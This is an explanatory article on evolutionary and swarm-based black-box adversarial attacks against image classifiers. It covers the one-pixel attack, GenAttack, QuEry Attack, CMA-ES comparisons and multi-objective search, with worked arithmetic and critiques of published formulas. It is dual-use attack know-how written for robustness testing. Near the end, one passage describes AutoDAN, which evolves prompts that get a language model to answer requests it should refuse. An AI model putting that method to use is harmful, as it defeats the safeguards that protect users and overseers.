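# Evolutionary and particle-swarm search for adversarial images, and how results differ between datasets

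## Adversarial images, query access and population search

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier that labelled the original correctly now mislabels it. The change, called the perturbation, is often too faint for a person to notice. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, show a photograph that a neural network labels "goose" with 99.9% confidence. After they shift the colour values by at most a twentieth of their range, the same network labels it "park bench".

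An attacker who has a network's weights can use calculus to compute a change that makes it misclassify an image, but one who can only submit images and see the outputs has to search for such a change. Evolutionary algorithms and particle swarms are two families of search methods that need only those outputs. Both keep a set of candidate images, score each one by the classifier's response, and use the better ones to decide where to search next. Researchers usually test these methods on CIFAR-10, which has tiny images, or ImageNet, which has much larger ones, and results from one dataset do not fully carry over to the other.

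### Definition and goals

Write $h(x)$ for the classifier's output on an image $x$: a list of scores, one per class, that add up to one. The predicted label is the class with the highest score. Let $\kappa$ be the true label, and suppose the classifier gets $x$ right. Then $\bar{x}$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

$$\arg\max_j h(\bar{x})_j \neq \kappa \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert \bar{x} - x \rVert \leq \varepsilon .$$

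The second condition limits a measured distance between the images to approximate "looks the same to a person", since a human observer can't be put inside an optimisation loop. Roith and colleagues admit that similarity is only an intuition here. The approximation is rough. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes a great many values, but nobody would notice.

The definition doesn't require the classifier to be confident in its mistake. "Park bench" scored only 18.9%, which was enough because every other class scored lower.

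An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the tester picks a wrong label $t$ in advance, and the first condition becomes $\arg\max_j h(\bar{x})_j = t$. In *Adversarial Examples*, a survey of the early literature, Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) note that untargeted attacks are easier because more labels count as success, and that the two kinds of attack are the same when there are only two classes. A targeted attack has to hit one particular label out of nine wrong ones when there are ten classes, and one out of 999 when there are 1,000.

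Papers also pose the search problem in two different ways. Roith and colleagues fix the perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ and push the classifier as far towards error as they can within it. Yuan and colleagues require the wrong label and minimise the perturbation. The first method gives a yes or no for each image and the second gives a distance, so readers can't compare the two kinds of result without some conversion.

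### Scores or labels

In a black-box attack, which Roith and colleagues prefer to call "closed-box", the attacker sees only the classifier's outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, divides these attacks by what the classifier returns. Score-based attacks use the confidence for each class, and decision-based attacks use only the final label.

Access to scores gives a tester much more information than access to labels alone. Suppose a three-class network gives an original image scores of 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for frog, and a candidate perturbation changes these to 0.55, 0.38 and 0.07. A tester who sees the scores knows that cat's lead over dog fell from 0.50 to 0.17, so the candidate is worth keeping. A tester who sees only the labels gets "cat" both times and can't tell whether the candidate helped.

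That lead, usually called the margin, is a common thing to optimise when scores are available. The attack succeeds once the margin drops below zero. (Roith and colleagues use the same quantity with its sign flipped, so success should mean a positive value; the inequality in their text points the wrong way.)

Label-only, or decision-based, attacks get round the problem by starting from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, which may look nothing like the original. In *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) explain that these attacks usually then move towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Score-based attacks usually start at the clean image and move outwards towards the boundary between classes.

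Zheng and colleagues also count transfer attacks as black-box. In these attacks, the attacker builds the adversarial image on a different network, called a surrogate, and hopes it also fools the target.

### Three ways to measure a perturbation

In a colour image with 8-bit values, every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. For example, one pixel could change by +3 in red and −2 in green, and a second by +6 in blue, while all other values stay the same.

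The L0 size is the number of pixels that change, here 2. (A paper that counts individual values instead of pixels would report 3.) The L2 size is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the summed squares:

$$\sqrt{3^2 + (-2)^2 + 6^2} = \sqrt{49} = 7 .$$

The L∞ size is the largest change to any single value, which is 6.

Many programs rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, the same perturbation has an L2 size of 7/255, about 0.027, and an L∞ size of 6/255, about 0.024. The perturbation bound ε is the largest L∞ size that the tester allows. Roith and colleagues set ε to 0.05, or 12.75/255, which is slightly more than twice the L∞ size of this perturbation.

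These measures allow very different changes to an image. Under an L∞ bound of 6/255, a search can alter every value in the image by up to six steps. Under an L0 bound of one pixel, as in the one-pixel attack, it can change only one pixel, but to any colour.

### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* gives the split as 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images per class. Each image is stored as a row of 3,072 numbers.

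ImageNet is far bigger, and in attack papers the name nearly always refers to the 1,000-class subset used in the contest described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). This subset has over a million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). Researchers usually rescale the images to 224×224 or 299×299 pixels before classifying them.

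| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet at 224×224 | ImageNet at 299×299 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Values per image | 3,072 | 150,528 | 268,203 |
| L2 size if every value moves by 6 steps | 333 | 2,328 | 3,107 |

The bottom row follows from the image sizes. The same L∞ bound allows a perturbation seven times as long on a 224×224 image as on a CIFAR-10 image, because the larger image has 49 times as many values to change. A search on the larger image therefore has more variables to handle but can also make more total change, and it isn't obvious in advance which effect matters more.

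For attacks that query the target, Zheng and colleagues use all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. They checked the ImageNet sample by drawing five different sets of 1,000, and concluded that one image per class was diverse enough to give reliable results.

### Why search without gradients

A tester who has the classifier's weights can compute the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel value to increase the error. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every value by ε in that direction in a single step, so it needs no search.

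Without the weights, the tester could try to estimate the gradient by querying the classifier. Raising one input value slightly, then lowering it, and comparing the scores gives the slope for that value. A full gradient takes two queries per value, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image and 301,056 for an ImageNet image at 224×224. Roith and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries for an entire attack in their CIFAR-10 experiments. Yuan and colleagues describe an attack by Chen and colleagues that uses this principle but updates randomly chosen values instead of all of them, though it still needed many queries.

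A population search instead uses each query to score a candidate that changes many values at once, and the score measures how well the whole combination works. It doesn't need a slope, so it still runs when no useful slope exists, for instance when the search has to choose which pixels to alter or when the model returns only labels. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this case at length in their survey, *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*.

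In the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, which covers attacks published up to 2023, the best score-based attacks combine queries with gradients from a surrogate network, so population search can't be assumed to be the strongest black-box method. A tester who has a network similar to the target should probably start with those attacks. Population search makes more sense when no good surrogate exists, or when the tester wants a result that doesn't depend on the choice of surrogate.

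### The common loop

Most of these searches share a skeleton, which Dong and colleagues set out in general form. Applied to an untargeted attack on an image, it goes like this:

1. Make $N$ starting candidates, typically the original image plus random noise within the bound.
2. Send each candidate to the classifier and turn the answer into a single number, its fitness.
3. Stop if some candidate gets a wrong label, or if the query budget has run out.
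4. Choose parents from the population, favouring the fitter candidates.
5. Vary the parents to make new candidates, by mixing them, adding noise, or both.
6. Score the new candidates, decide which of the old and new ones survive, and return to step 3.

Almost the entire cost lies in the scoring. A search that scores 50 new candidates per round uses up 10,000 queries in 200 rounds.

Variation can move a candidate outside the perturbation bound, so the search has to bring it back. The easy fix is to correct only the copy sent to the classifier and leave the candidate itself outside the bound. But different candidates can then become the same submitted image and get the same score, which gives the search no information about which one to prefer.

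Roith and colleagues measured how much the lazy fix harms targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, using an evolution strategy called diagonal CMA. With the fix, the attack failed on 0.5% of images and needed an average of 984 queries when it succeeded. They then rewrote each candidate as $x + \varepsilon \tanh(w)$, which stays within the bound for any $w$ because tanh lies between −1 and 1. With this change, the attack succeeded on every image and needed an average of 840 queries.

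The main families differ in steps 4 to 6. A genetic algorithm combines parts of two good parents into a child, then makes a few random changes (mutations). GenAttack, an early black-box attack, evolved perturbations this way.

Differential evolution makes a new candidate by scaling the difference between two members of the population and adding it to a third. The new candidate replaces an existing one only if it scores at least as well.

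An evolution strategy samples candidates at random around a central point, then moves that point towards the ones that scored well. Some versions, such as CMA, also adapt how widely they spread the candidates in each direction.

A particle swarm fits this general pattern less closely because it usually discards no candidates. Each candidate keeps moving through the space of images, drawn towards both the best position it has found so far and the best the swarm has found.

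NIST traces early attacks on learned classifiers to 1988 and, for spam filters, to 2004. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Biggio and colleagues used gradients to generate adversarial examples, a term Szegedy's group coined. Nguyen and colleagues then used an evolutionary algorithm to produce pictures that people could not recognize but networks classified with 99% confidence. Those pictures were not made by altering an original, so they fall outside the definition above. Su and colleagues applied differential evolution to real images in the one-pixel attack. According to Roith and colleagues, particle swarms were used in the field before natural evolution strategies, a popular kind of evolution strategy. In *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025) evolved the inputs of an image generator instead of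 the pixels, with success rates of up to 35% on handwritten digits and 75% on object images.

### Two objectives at once

A tester may want a perturbation that fools the classifier and is also hard to see. These goals conflict, and to combine them into a single fitness score, the tester has to choose their relative weights beforehand. The alternative is to compare candidates on each objective separately.

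Candidate A *dominates* candidate B if A is at least as good as B on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate in the population dominates. Suppose we have three candidates for the same image, and lower is better for both the true-class score and the L2 size.

| Candidate | Score of the true class | L2 size |
|---|---|---|
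| A | 0.30 | 9 |
| B | 0.55 | 4 |
| C | 0.60 | 7 |

B dominates C because it has a lower score and a smaller perturbation. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since A has a lower score than B but a larger perturbation. The front therefore consists of A and B, and C can be discarded.

A single fitness, "score plus $w$ times size", would also never select C. It would select A if $w$ is below 0.05 and B if $w$ is above 0.05. The tester would have to guess a sensible $w$ before seeing either, whereas keeping the front lets the tester postpone that decision.

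However, B is on the Pareto front without being an adversarial example. The classifier gives B's true class a score of 0.55, more than half of the total, so it still labels B correctly. A long front with many attractive trade-offs is therefore not evidence by itself that the attack works.

### Success rate, queries and who runs the tests

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified test images for which the search finds an adversarial example within a given perturbation bound and query budget. The rate means little without both limits. Some papers instead report the failure rate, which is one minus the success rate.

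A query is one image submitted and one answer received. NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, but the figure depends heavily on how one averages. Roith and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on InceptionV3, an ImageNet network, using consensus-based optimisation, a swarm-like method that pulls candidates towards a weighted average of the population. The attack failed on 1.5% of images. Successful runs took a median of 120 queries but a mean of 417, because a minority of images were much harder than the rest. Including the failed runs raises the mean to 561.

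Academic researchers publish many of these tests, either to compare attacks or to find out whether a new defence works. NIST notes that researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them against weak attacks, and that stronger attacks then broke them. Tramèr and colleagues alone got past 13 defences. A company that rents a classifier through a cloud service may be able to run only black-box tests.

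A developer who has the model's weights may still have reason to search without gradients. Some defences work by making the gradient useless, so a gradient attack can fail against them even if the model is still vulnerable. Preprocessing the image, for example with JPEG compression, can cause a similar problem.

These tests measure how well a classifier withstands a patient attacker with a good optimiser, but real attackers may not use one. In a study cited by NIST, Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing webpages had marked as uncertain. They identified 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimisation.

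## Searching with one score: differential evolution, genetic algorithms and evolution strategies

Published attacks that rank candidate images by a single fitness score differ widely in what a candidate consists of, what the score measures, where the search starts, and how they make new candidates from old ones. In some, the starting images already fool the classifier on more than half of the test images, and evolution only matters for the rest.

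### The one-pixel attack

In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) represented each candidate as five numbers: the column and row of one pixel, and its new red, green and blue values. The attack keeps 400 candidates and runs for at most 100 rounds. The initial positions are spread evenly over the image, and the initial colour values come from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127. Nearly a third of those values fall outside the valid range of 0 to 255, so if the program clips them, many candidates start with at least one colour value at 0 or 255.

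New candidates come from differential evolution. For each slot $i$ in the population, the program picks three candidates at random and computes

$$x_i' = x_{r1} + F\,(x_{r2} - x_{r3}), \qquad F = 0.5 .$$

Here is one update with made-up numbers:

| | Column | Row | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_{r1}$ | 12 | 20 | 200 | 40 | 90 |
| $x_{r2}$ | 18 | 9 | 250 | 120 | 30 |
| $x_{r3}$ | 10 | 15 | 130 | 160 | 70 |
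| Half of $x_{r2} - x_{r3}$ | 4 | −3 | 60 | −20 | −20 |
| New candidate | 16 | 17 | 260 | 20 | 70 |

The red value of 260 is too high, so the program lowers it to 255. It then compares the new candidate only with the old population member in slot $i$. Suppose the attack is untargeted and the old member lowers the true class's score to 0.62. The new candidate replaces the old member if it lowers the score to 0.55, but the program discards it if it only lowers the score to 0.70.

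*Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, a sequel by Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2018), describes the step as a difference between two candidates, which is the standard rule. But both papers print it as a sum, so anyone coding it from the original should check the sign. With a plus sign and $F = 0.5$, new candidates would land on average at twice the population's average position, and the search would run off the edge of the image.

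The rule needs no schedule of step sizes because steps are long while the candidates are scattered over the image and shrink once the candidates gather around a few sensitive pixels. It also preserves variety, since each new candidate can replace only the one in its own slot, so one excellent candidate can't displace 399 others at once. But the rule does arithmetic on positions, and a pixel halfway between two sensitive ones may not be sensitive itself. The fitness curves that Su and colleagues plotted fit both descriptions, since some fall smoothly and others drop abruptly between two rounds.

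On CIFAR-10 they ran targeted attacks that maximised the target class's score, and counted an untargeted success if any of the nine targets worked. On ImageNet they minimised the true class's score, but lowering it doesn't always bring the attack closer to success. With 1,000 classes, the lost score can go to many classes other than the nearest rival. If the true class falls from 0.40 to 0.30 while its nearest rival falls from 0.35 to 0.25, the fitness improves but the margin is still 0.05.

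The attack also needs many queries. It averaged 12,400 to 20,000 against three CIFAR-10 networks and 25,600 against AlexNet, an ImageNet network from 2012. A CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels, so trying every pixel in each of the eight colours whose red, green and blue values are all either 0 or 255 takes 8,192 queries. This sweep might miss some successes, but a tester should run it before crediting differential evolution with any advantage on images this small. At AlexNet's 227×227 pixels, the same sweep would take over 400,000 queries, so the case for a guided search is much stronger there.

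### Five pixels and a price on visibility

The one-pixel attack puts no limit on how far the chosen pixel's colour can move, and the average change was 123 to 145 steps per channel on the CIFAR-10 networks. In the sequel, Su and colleagues spread the change over five pixels, so a candidate became a 5×5 array, and they added a price for visible change:

$$\text{fitness} = 0.25\,P + 0.75\,C .$$

$P$ is the score of the true class. $C$ is the sum of the changes in red, green and blue, averaged over the altered pixels and divided by 256. Lower values are better.

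These weights set the trade-off between lowering $P$ and keeping $C$ small. Reducing $P$ from 1 to 0 lowers the fitness by 0.25, and a $C$ of one third cancels that gain. One third corresponds to about 85 steps over the three channels, or 28 per channel, so a stronger perturbation scores worse than no perturbation. The averages on the CIFAR-10 networks were between 15 and 26 steps per channel, just inside the limit. A tester who uses a weighted fitness like this therefore fixes the typical size of the perturbation before sending any queries.

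The stopping rule doesn't fit this fitness well. The search ends early only if some candidate scores below 0.007, which requires a total colour change of less than 2.4 steps per pixel even when $P$ is zero. All versions used the full 40,000 evaluations on average. Such a long search makes sense for someone who wants to keep shrinking the change after the label has flipped. A tester who only wants to know whether the label flips should check it at every query, since the classifier's output already includes the label.

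Su and colleagues also varied the search, using 500 images and a small convolutional network. Increasing $F$ from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the success rate from 70.6% to 72.0% and the average change from 20.3 to 25.7 steps. They also tried crossover, in which a new candidate copies the positions or colours of the member it competes with. Across nine settings, the success rate stayed between 70.9% and 72.3%, and the best result came with both kinds of crossover almost switched off.

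With 500 images, a rate of 72% has a sampling error of about two points, so these success rates are too close to tell the settings apart. The effect of $F$ on visibility looks more reliable. They explain the crossover result by saying that position and colour belong together, since a colour that works at one pixel won't necessarily work at another. That seems plausible, and it is a reason not to split up numbers that only work in combination.

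### GenAttack

Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, let the search change every value in the image, within an L∞ bound, and aimed it at a chosen label $t$. The population starts as copies of the original image with uniform random noise added. Its fitness, which the search maximises, is the log-odds of the target class:

$$\text{fitness}(x) = \log h(x)_t - \log \sum_{j \neq t} h(x)_j .$$

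The logarithm helps because a targeted attack may start with a tiny score for the target. If a candidate raises that score from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the raw score barely changes, but the fitness rises by 0.69, the same as for a change from 0.01 to 0.02. The search can therefore rank candidates while it is still far from success.

In each round the best candidate passes unchanged into the next population, a practice called elitism, and the attack stops if the classifier gives it label $t$. To fill the other places, the program draws pairs of parents with probability proportional to $\exp(\text{fitness}/\tau)$. If the "temperature" $\tau$ is 1, this weight equals the odds of the target, so a candidate with twice the odds is twice as likely to become a parent. A child takes each value at random from one of its two parents. Mutation then changes each value with probability $\rho$ by adding uniform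 noise from a range of $\pm\alpha$ times the bound, and clipping brings the child back inside the bound.

There is a catch in the crossover. Alzantot and colleagues write the chance of taking a value from parent 1 as

$$p = \frac{\text{fitness}_1}{\text{fitness}_1 + \text{fitness}_2} .$$

Log-odds are negative whenever the target has less than half of the total score, and the attack ends once any candidate gets past half, so both parents' fitness values are negative throughout the search. If parent 1 has a fitness of −4 and parent 2 a fitness of −2, $p$ is two thirds, and the child takes most of its values from the weaker parent. The text also calls $p$ and $1-p$ "selection probabilities", so the intended ratio may be the one used for drawing parents, which favours the stronger parent. Anyone rebuilding GenAttack should use that ratio or check the released code.

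For CIFAR-10, the attack used a very small population of six candidates, with $\rho = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 1$, so mutation changes about 154 of the 3,072 values in each child. In a test on 20 images, larger populations needed fewer rounds but more queries, which the tester wants to limit.

On ImageNet the two mutation parameters shrink when the search gets stuck:

$$\rho = \max(0.1,\ 0.5 \times 0.9^k), \qquad \alpha = \max(0.15,\ 0.4 \times 0.9^k) .$$

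Here $k$ goes up by one whenever the best candidate fails to improve for 100 rounds in a row. Heavy mutation makes quick progress early but later spoils more than it improves. $\rho$ reaches its floor after 16 of these 100-round stretches, or about 9,600 queries without progress. The median successful attack needed 11,081 queries in total, so a typical run probably ends before $\rho$ reaches its floor.

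A plain version of GenAttack needed a median of 97,493 queries on the same network. But the improved version also evolves a smaller perturbation and enlarges it to fit the image, so the ninefold reduction in queries can't be credited to the shrinking parameters alone. In a separate test, though, a decaying mutation rate beat fixed ones.

The most quoted result is that GenAttack needed 2,568 times fewer queries on CIFAR-10 than ZOO, the attack by Chen and colleagues that estimates the gradient one value at a time. This gap is due more to ZOO's inefficiency than to the strength of genetic algorithms. On ImageNet, GenAttack needed 11,081 queries, while two newer attacks that estimate the gradient more efficiently needed 13,099 and 14,737.

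GenAttack can go wrong at the selection step. Suppose $\tau$ is 1 and one of the six candidates leads the other five by 3 units of log-odds. Its weight is then 20 times that of each other candidate, so it fills about 80% of the parent places, and in roughly 64% of pairs both parents are that candidate. Crossover does nothing for those pairs, so most of the new population consists of copies of a single image with random noise added.

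### QuEry Attack

Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022), in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, point out that people use this kind of selection less often nowadays because of its known problems. They also object that GenAttack's fitness ignores the distance between the images. Their own design, QuEry Attack, is untargeted and minimises

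$$\text{fitness}(\hat{x}) = f_y(\hat{x}) - \max_{c \neq y} f_c(\hat{x}) + \lambda \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2, \qquad \lambda = 1 .$$

The first two terms are the margin between the true class $y$ and the highest-scoring other class. Here $f$ stands for the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. A tester who only gets the probabilities can recover the margin by taking logarithms. For example, probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20 give a margin of $\log(0.70/0.20)$, or 1.25. Unlike the true-class score, the margin can't shrink without the image getting closer to a wrong label.

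Lapid and colleagues added the L2 penalty because most of their adversarial examples had ended up at the edge of the permitted range, and they preferred ones closer to the original. They used the same $\lambda$ for every dataset, which is a problem because L2 size grows with image size. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation that changes every value by the full 6/255 allowed has an L2 size of 1.3 on a CIFAR-10 image and 9.1 on an ImageNet image at 224×224. On the larger image, a candidate with a margin of 1 and a size of 9 would rank below one with a margin of 6 and a size of 3, although the first is much closer to success. Dividing the L2 size by the square root of the number of values would remove this dependence on image size.

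Each starting image is the original with vertical stripes one pixel wide, in which each colour channel is shifted up or down by the full ε. The idea comes from the Square Attack, a random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found convolutional networks especially vulnerable to such patterns. On three ImageNet networks with bounds of 12/255 or more, the median attack needed between 1 and 22 queries. The starting population has 70 members, so for at least half of the images the attack ended before any evolution took place. The medians rose above 70 only at 6/255, where they were between 77 and 276.

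When evolution does start, the program selects each parent by tournament, drawing 25 of the 70 candidates at random and taking the best. Only rank counts, so a candidate gains nothing extra from leading by a wide margin. Selection pressure is still severe, because about nine in ten parents come from the top five candidates. Each pair of parents produces one unmutated child and two mutated ones. The next population consists of the 69 children from 23 pairs, plus the best candidate from the current population.

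Crossover flattens each parent image into one sequence of pixels, picks two points, and swaps everything between them. If the program reads the image row by row, the parents exchange a horizontal band. This keeps most local patterns intact, whereas GenAttack's value-by-value mixing breaks them up. Lapid and colleagues also tried a single point and found that two worked better.

Mutation adds a square of constant colour. Each channel changes by either −2ε or 2ε before clipping, so every value inside the square ends up at the edge of its permitted range. The side of the square is $\sqrt{p \cdot h \cdot w}$ pixels, rounded to the nearest whole number, for an image of height $h$ and width $w$. The initial $p = 0.1$ gives a side of 10 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 71 on ImageNet at 224×224. The value of $p$ halves after 40 queries, then again after 200, 800 and 4,000, and the squares eventually shrink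 to 1 and 4 pixels. Since scoring the first population already takes 70 queries, $p$ has halved once before the first mutation under the printed schedule, and the first squares would have sides of 7 and 50 pixels.

The stripes and squares draw on prior knowledge about convolutional networks, which scan an image with small square filters. They make the attack fast against these networks, but the advantage may not carry over to other kinds. Lapid and colleagues left vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, for later work.

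### Learning which pixels should move together

QuEry Attack changes neighbouring pixels together because its designers built that behaviour in. An evolution strategy can in principle learn it from the classifier's outputs. It stores a probability distribution instead of a set of parents. In covariance matrix adaptation (CMA-ES), this distribution is a multidimensional bell curve with a centre $m$, an overall width $\sigma$ and a matrix $C$ that records how much each value varies and which values tend to vary together.

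Each round moves the centre towards the candidates that scored well and also changes the matrix. *Natural Gradient Interpretation of Rank-One Update in CMA-ES* (2024) gives the update as

$$C \leftarrow C + c_1\,(p\,p^\top - C) + c_\mu \sum_i w_i\,(y_i\,y_i^\top - C) .$$

The vector $y_i$ is the step from the centre to the $i$-th best candidate, in units of $\sigma$, and the weight $w_i$ is larger for better candidates. The vector $p$ is a running average of the centre's past moves. The learning rates $c_1$ and $c_\mu$ control how quickly new evidence replaces old. According to *Evolution Attack On Neural Networks* (2019), which applied CMA-ES to image classifiers, the last term becomes more important as the population grows.

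A case with two variables shows the effect. Let $C$ start as the identity matrix, so that both variables vary equally and independently. Set $c_1 = 0$ and $c_\mu = 0.2$, and suppose a single good candidate lies at $y = (2, 1)$ with a weight of 1. Then

$$C = 0.8 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 0.2 \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 1.0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

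In the next round, candidates will vary more in the first variable, and the two variables will tend to rise and fall together. On an image, the same mechanism could lead the search to darken a whole patch if that works better than darkening scattered pixels.

The drawback is the size of the matrix $C$, which has a row and a column for every variable. For an ImageNet image at 224×224, which has 150,528 values, $C$ would have 22.7 billion entries and take up about 91 gigabytes at four bytes each. Drawing candidates also requires a square root of $C$, and the time to compute it by the standard method grows with the cube of the number of variables. This step would take nearly 118,000 times as long for an ImageNet image as for a CIFAR-10 image.

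Even with unlimited memory, the search would have too little evidence. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016), a tutorial, notes that the weighted sum from $\mu$ selected candidates has a rank of at most $\mu$, so one round provides information about at most $\mu$ directions. With 25 candidates per round, that is at most 25 of 150,528 directions.

One solution is to keep only the diagonal of $C$, as Roith and colleagues did. This requires one number per variable but loses the information about which pixels should change together. The other is to evolve fewer variables.

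### Three evolution strategies on the same images

Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021), in *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, used the second approach. They evolved a perturbation of 32×32 pixels and enlarged it so that each value covered a 7×7 block of the 224×224 image. This reduces $C$ to 9.4 million entries, or 38 megabytes. They then compared CMA-ES with two simpler strategies.

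The (1+1)-ES keeps one candidate, makes one random variation of it, and retains the better of the two. It adjusts its step length so that about one variation in five is an improvement. Natural evolution strategies (NES) estimate how to shift their sampling distribution to raise the average fitness of its samples. Each attack had 10,000 queries, and untargeted attacks maximised a fitness equal to the negative logarithm of the true-class score.

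With a bound of 0.05, or 12.75/255, CMA-ES succeeded on 100% of images against VGG-16, 98.9% against Inception-v3 and 99.9% against ResNet-50. NES succeeded on 94.9%, 86.9% and 89.8% respectively, and (1+1)-ES on 80.2%, 69.5% and 70.7%. All three networks date from 2014 or 2015. Qiu and colleagues don't give the number of test images, but the ResNet-50 rate for CMA-ES, 99.87% to two decimal places, requires at least about 740.

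They also varied the bound on ResNet-50:

| Bound | (1+1)-ES | NES | CMA-ES | Median queries, CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.55/255 | 22.1% | 35.7% | 83.5% | 1,276 |
| 7.65/255 | 48.6% | 71.0% | 99.6% | 335 |
| 12.75/255 | 70.7% | 89.8% | 99.9% | 21 |
| 17.85/255 | 86.4% | 96.6% | 100% | 3 |
| 22.95/255 | 95.3% | 98.9% | 100% | 1 |

CMA-ES draws 25 candidates per round, and at bounds of 12.75/255 (0.05) and above, the attack on the median image succeeded in the first round, before the strategy had adapted. Qiu and colleagues say that random noise is enough at these bounds. The starting values come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If those values are on the same scale as the bound of 0.05, clipping sets 96% of them to the limit, and the first candidates are blocks of full-strength random colour, which are strong attacks even without any search, like the stripes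 in QuEry Attack.

The tight bounds are a better test of the search, and CMA-ES far outperforms the other methods under them. The gap was even wider in targeted attacks on ResNet-50, where CMA-ES succeeded on 77.1% of images, compared with 6.2% for (1+1)-ES and 4.2% for NES.

It's less clear why CMA-ES did better. It probably didn't learn which blocks should move together, because its covariance matrix has 4.7 million independent entries for 3,072 variables, and 10,000 queries can determine only a small part of them. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the population made the difference, since they ran both rivals with one candidate at a time, but they say this needs further study. NES estimates a direction from its samples, and an estimate from a single sample is very noisy, so these results are weak evidence of how NES would perform with a normal batch.

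*Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives some later support to the population explanation. It used a local search to show that a closely related problem is multimodal, meaning it has many separate peaks where a search can get stuck. A search that keeps only one candidate has no information about better peaks elsewhere. But this isn't a direct test either. Running CMA-ES with $C$ frozen at the identity matrix would show how much the adaptation contributes, and it would take little compute.

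Qiu and colleagues also suggest that (1+1)-ES may suit testers who can make only a few queries, partly because its successful attacks on ResNet-50 took a mean of 89 queries, compared with 281 for CMA-ES. This comparison is misleading because (1+1)-ES failed on 29% of the images, so its mean covers only the easier ones. With failures included, the means are 2,994 queries for (1+1)-ES and 294 for CMA-ES. The medians, which also include failures, are nearly equal at 17 and 21.

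### From scores to labels

In their 2026 survey, Dong and colleagues trace how image attacks developed from the one-pixel attack and GenAttack. Some later work refined these methods. POBA-GA, a genetic algorithm from 2019, balances attack strength against perturbation size, much as QuEry Attack does. More recently, Zhao and colleagues used differential evolution to find many one-pixel examples in different parts of the same image, which shows where a network is vulnerable as well as whether it is.

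The larger trend in the survey is towards attacks that get less information from the classifier. When the classifier returns only a label, none of the fitness formulas above works, so the search has to use distance from the original image as the fitness. The tester can compute that distance without a query, and uses each query only to check whether the classifier still mislabels the candidate.

SparseEvo, from 2022, works this way with an L0 objective. Each candidate is a mask with one bit per pixel, marking which pixels to change, and the search looks for a mask that changes as few pixels as possible while keeping the label wrong. A 224×224 image involves 50,176 of these yes-or-no choices, and a gradient would be little help in making them even if the attacker had one.

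Tajima and Ono (2024), in *EvolBA* (spelled "EvoIBA" in the survey), applied CMA-ES to the label-only setting with the L2 size of the perturbation as the objective. They argue that earlier label-only attacks get stuck because they search only a small region. Their attack therefore starts from images generated by a formula, fractals according to Dong and colleagues, and occasionally jumps to other regions. It keeps only the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which makes it practical on large images. Tajima and Ono found smaller perturbations than earlier methods did on images that are difficult for those methods. This does not show that EvolBA is better overall, and it may not help a tester whose images are mostly easy.

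Dong and colleagues also discuss a genetic algorithm used outside image classification. AutoDAN, from 2024, evolves prompts that get a language model to answer requests it should refuse. It ranks each prompt by how likely the model is to begin the wanted reply. This is close to GenAttack's fitness function, with text in place of the target class.

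## Searching for trade-offs between attack strength and visible change

The five-pixel attack and QuEry Attack both set the penalty for a larger perturbation before the first query, so a tester who finds the result too visible has to change the penalty and repeat the search. A search for a Pareto front lets the tester choose the trade-off afterwards, but it usually takes more queries, so it is only worthwhile if the tester has a use for more than one candidate on the front.

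### What a weighted sum can't find

A tester could repeat a weighted search with different weights. Deng, Zhang and Wang (2019), in *A multi-objective examples generation approach to fool the deep neural networks*, objected that this means solving several optimisation problems, and that setting the weights still can't guarantee the best result on both objectives. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) notes that weights often need fine tuning to stop one objective from dominating.

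Weighted sums also can't select some trade-offs, whatever the weights. Suppose three candidates have true-class probabilities of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.05 and sizes of 0.01, 0.07 and 0.10. None of them dominates another. But a straight line between the two extreme candidates reaches a probability of 0.50 at a size of 0.052, while the middle candidate has a size of 0.07. Every weighted sum therefore ranks at least one of the extremes ahead of the middle candidate. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, give this as a reason to avoid weighted sums, which typically work well only when the front is convex, meaning that no candidate on it lies above the straight line between two others.

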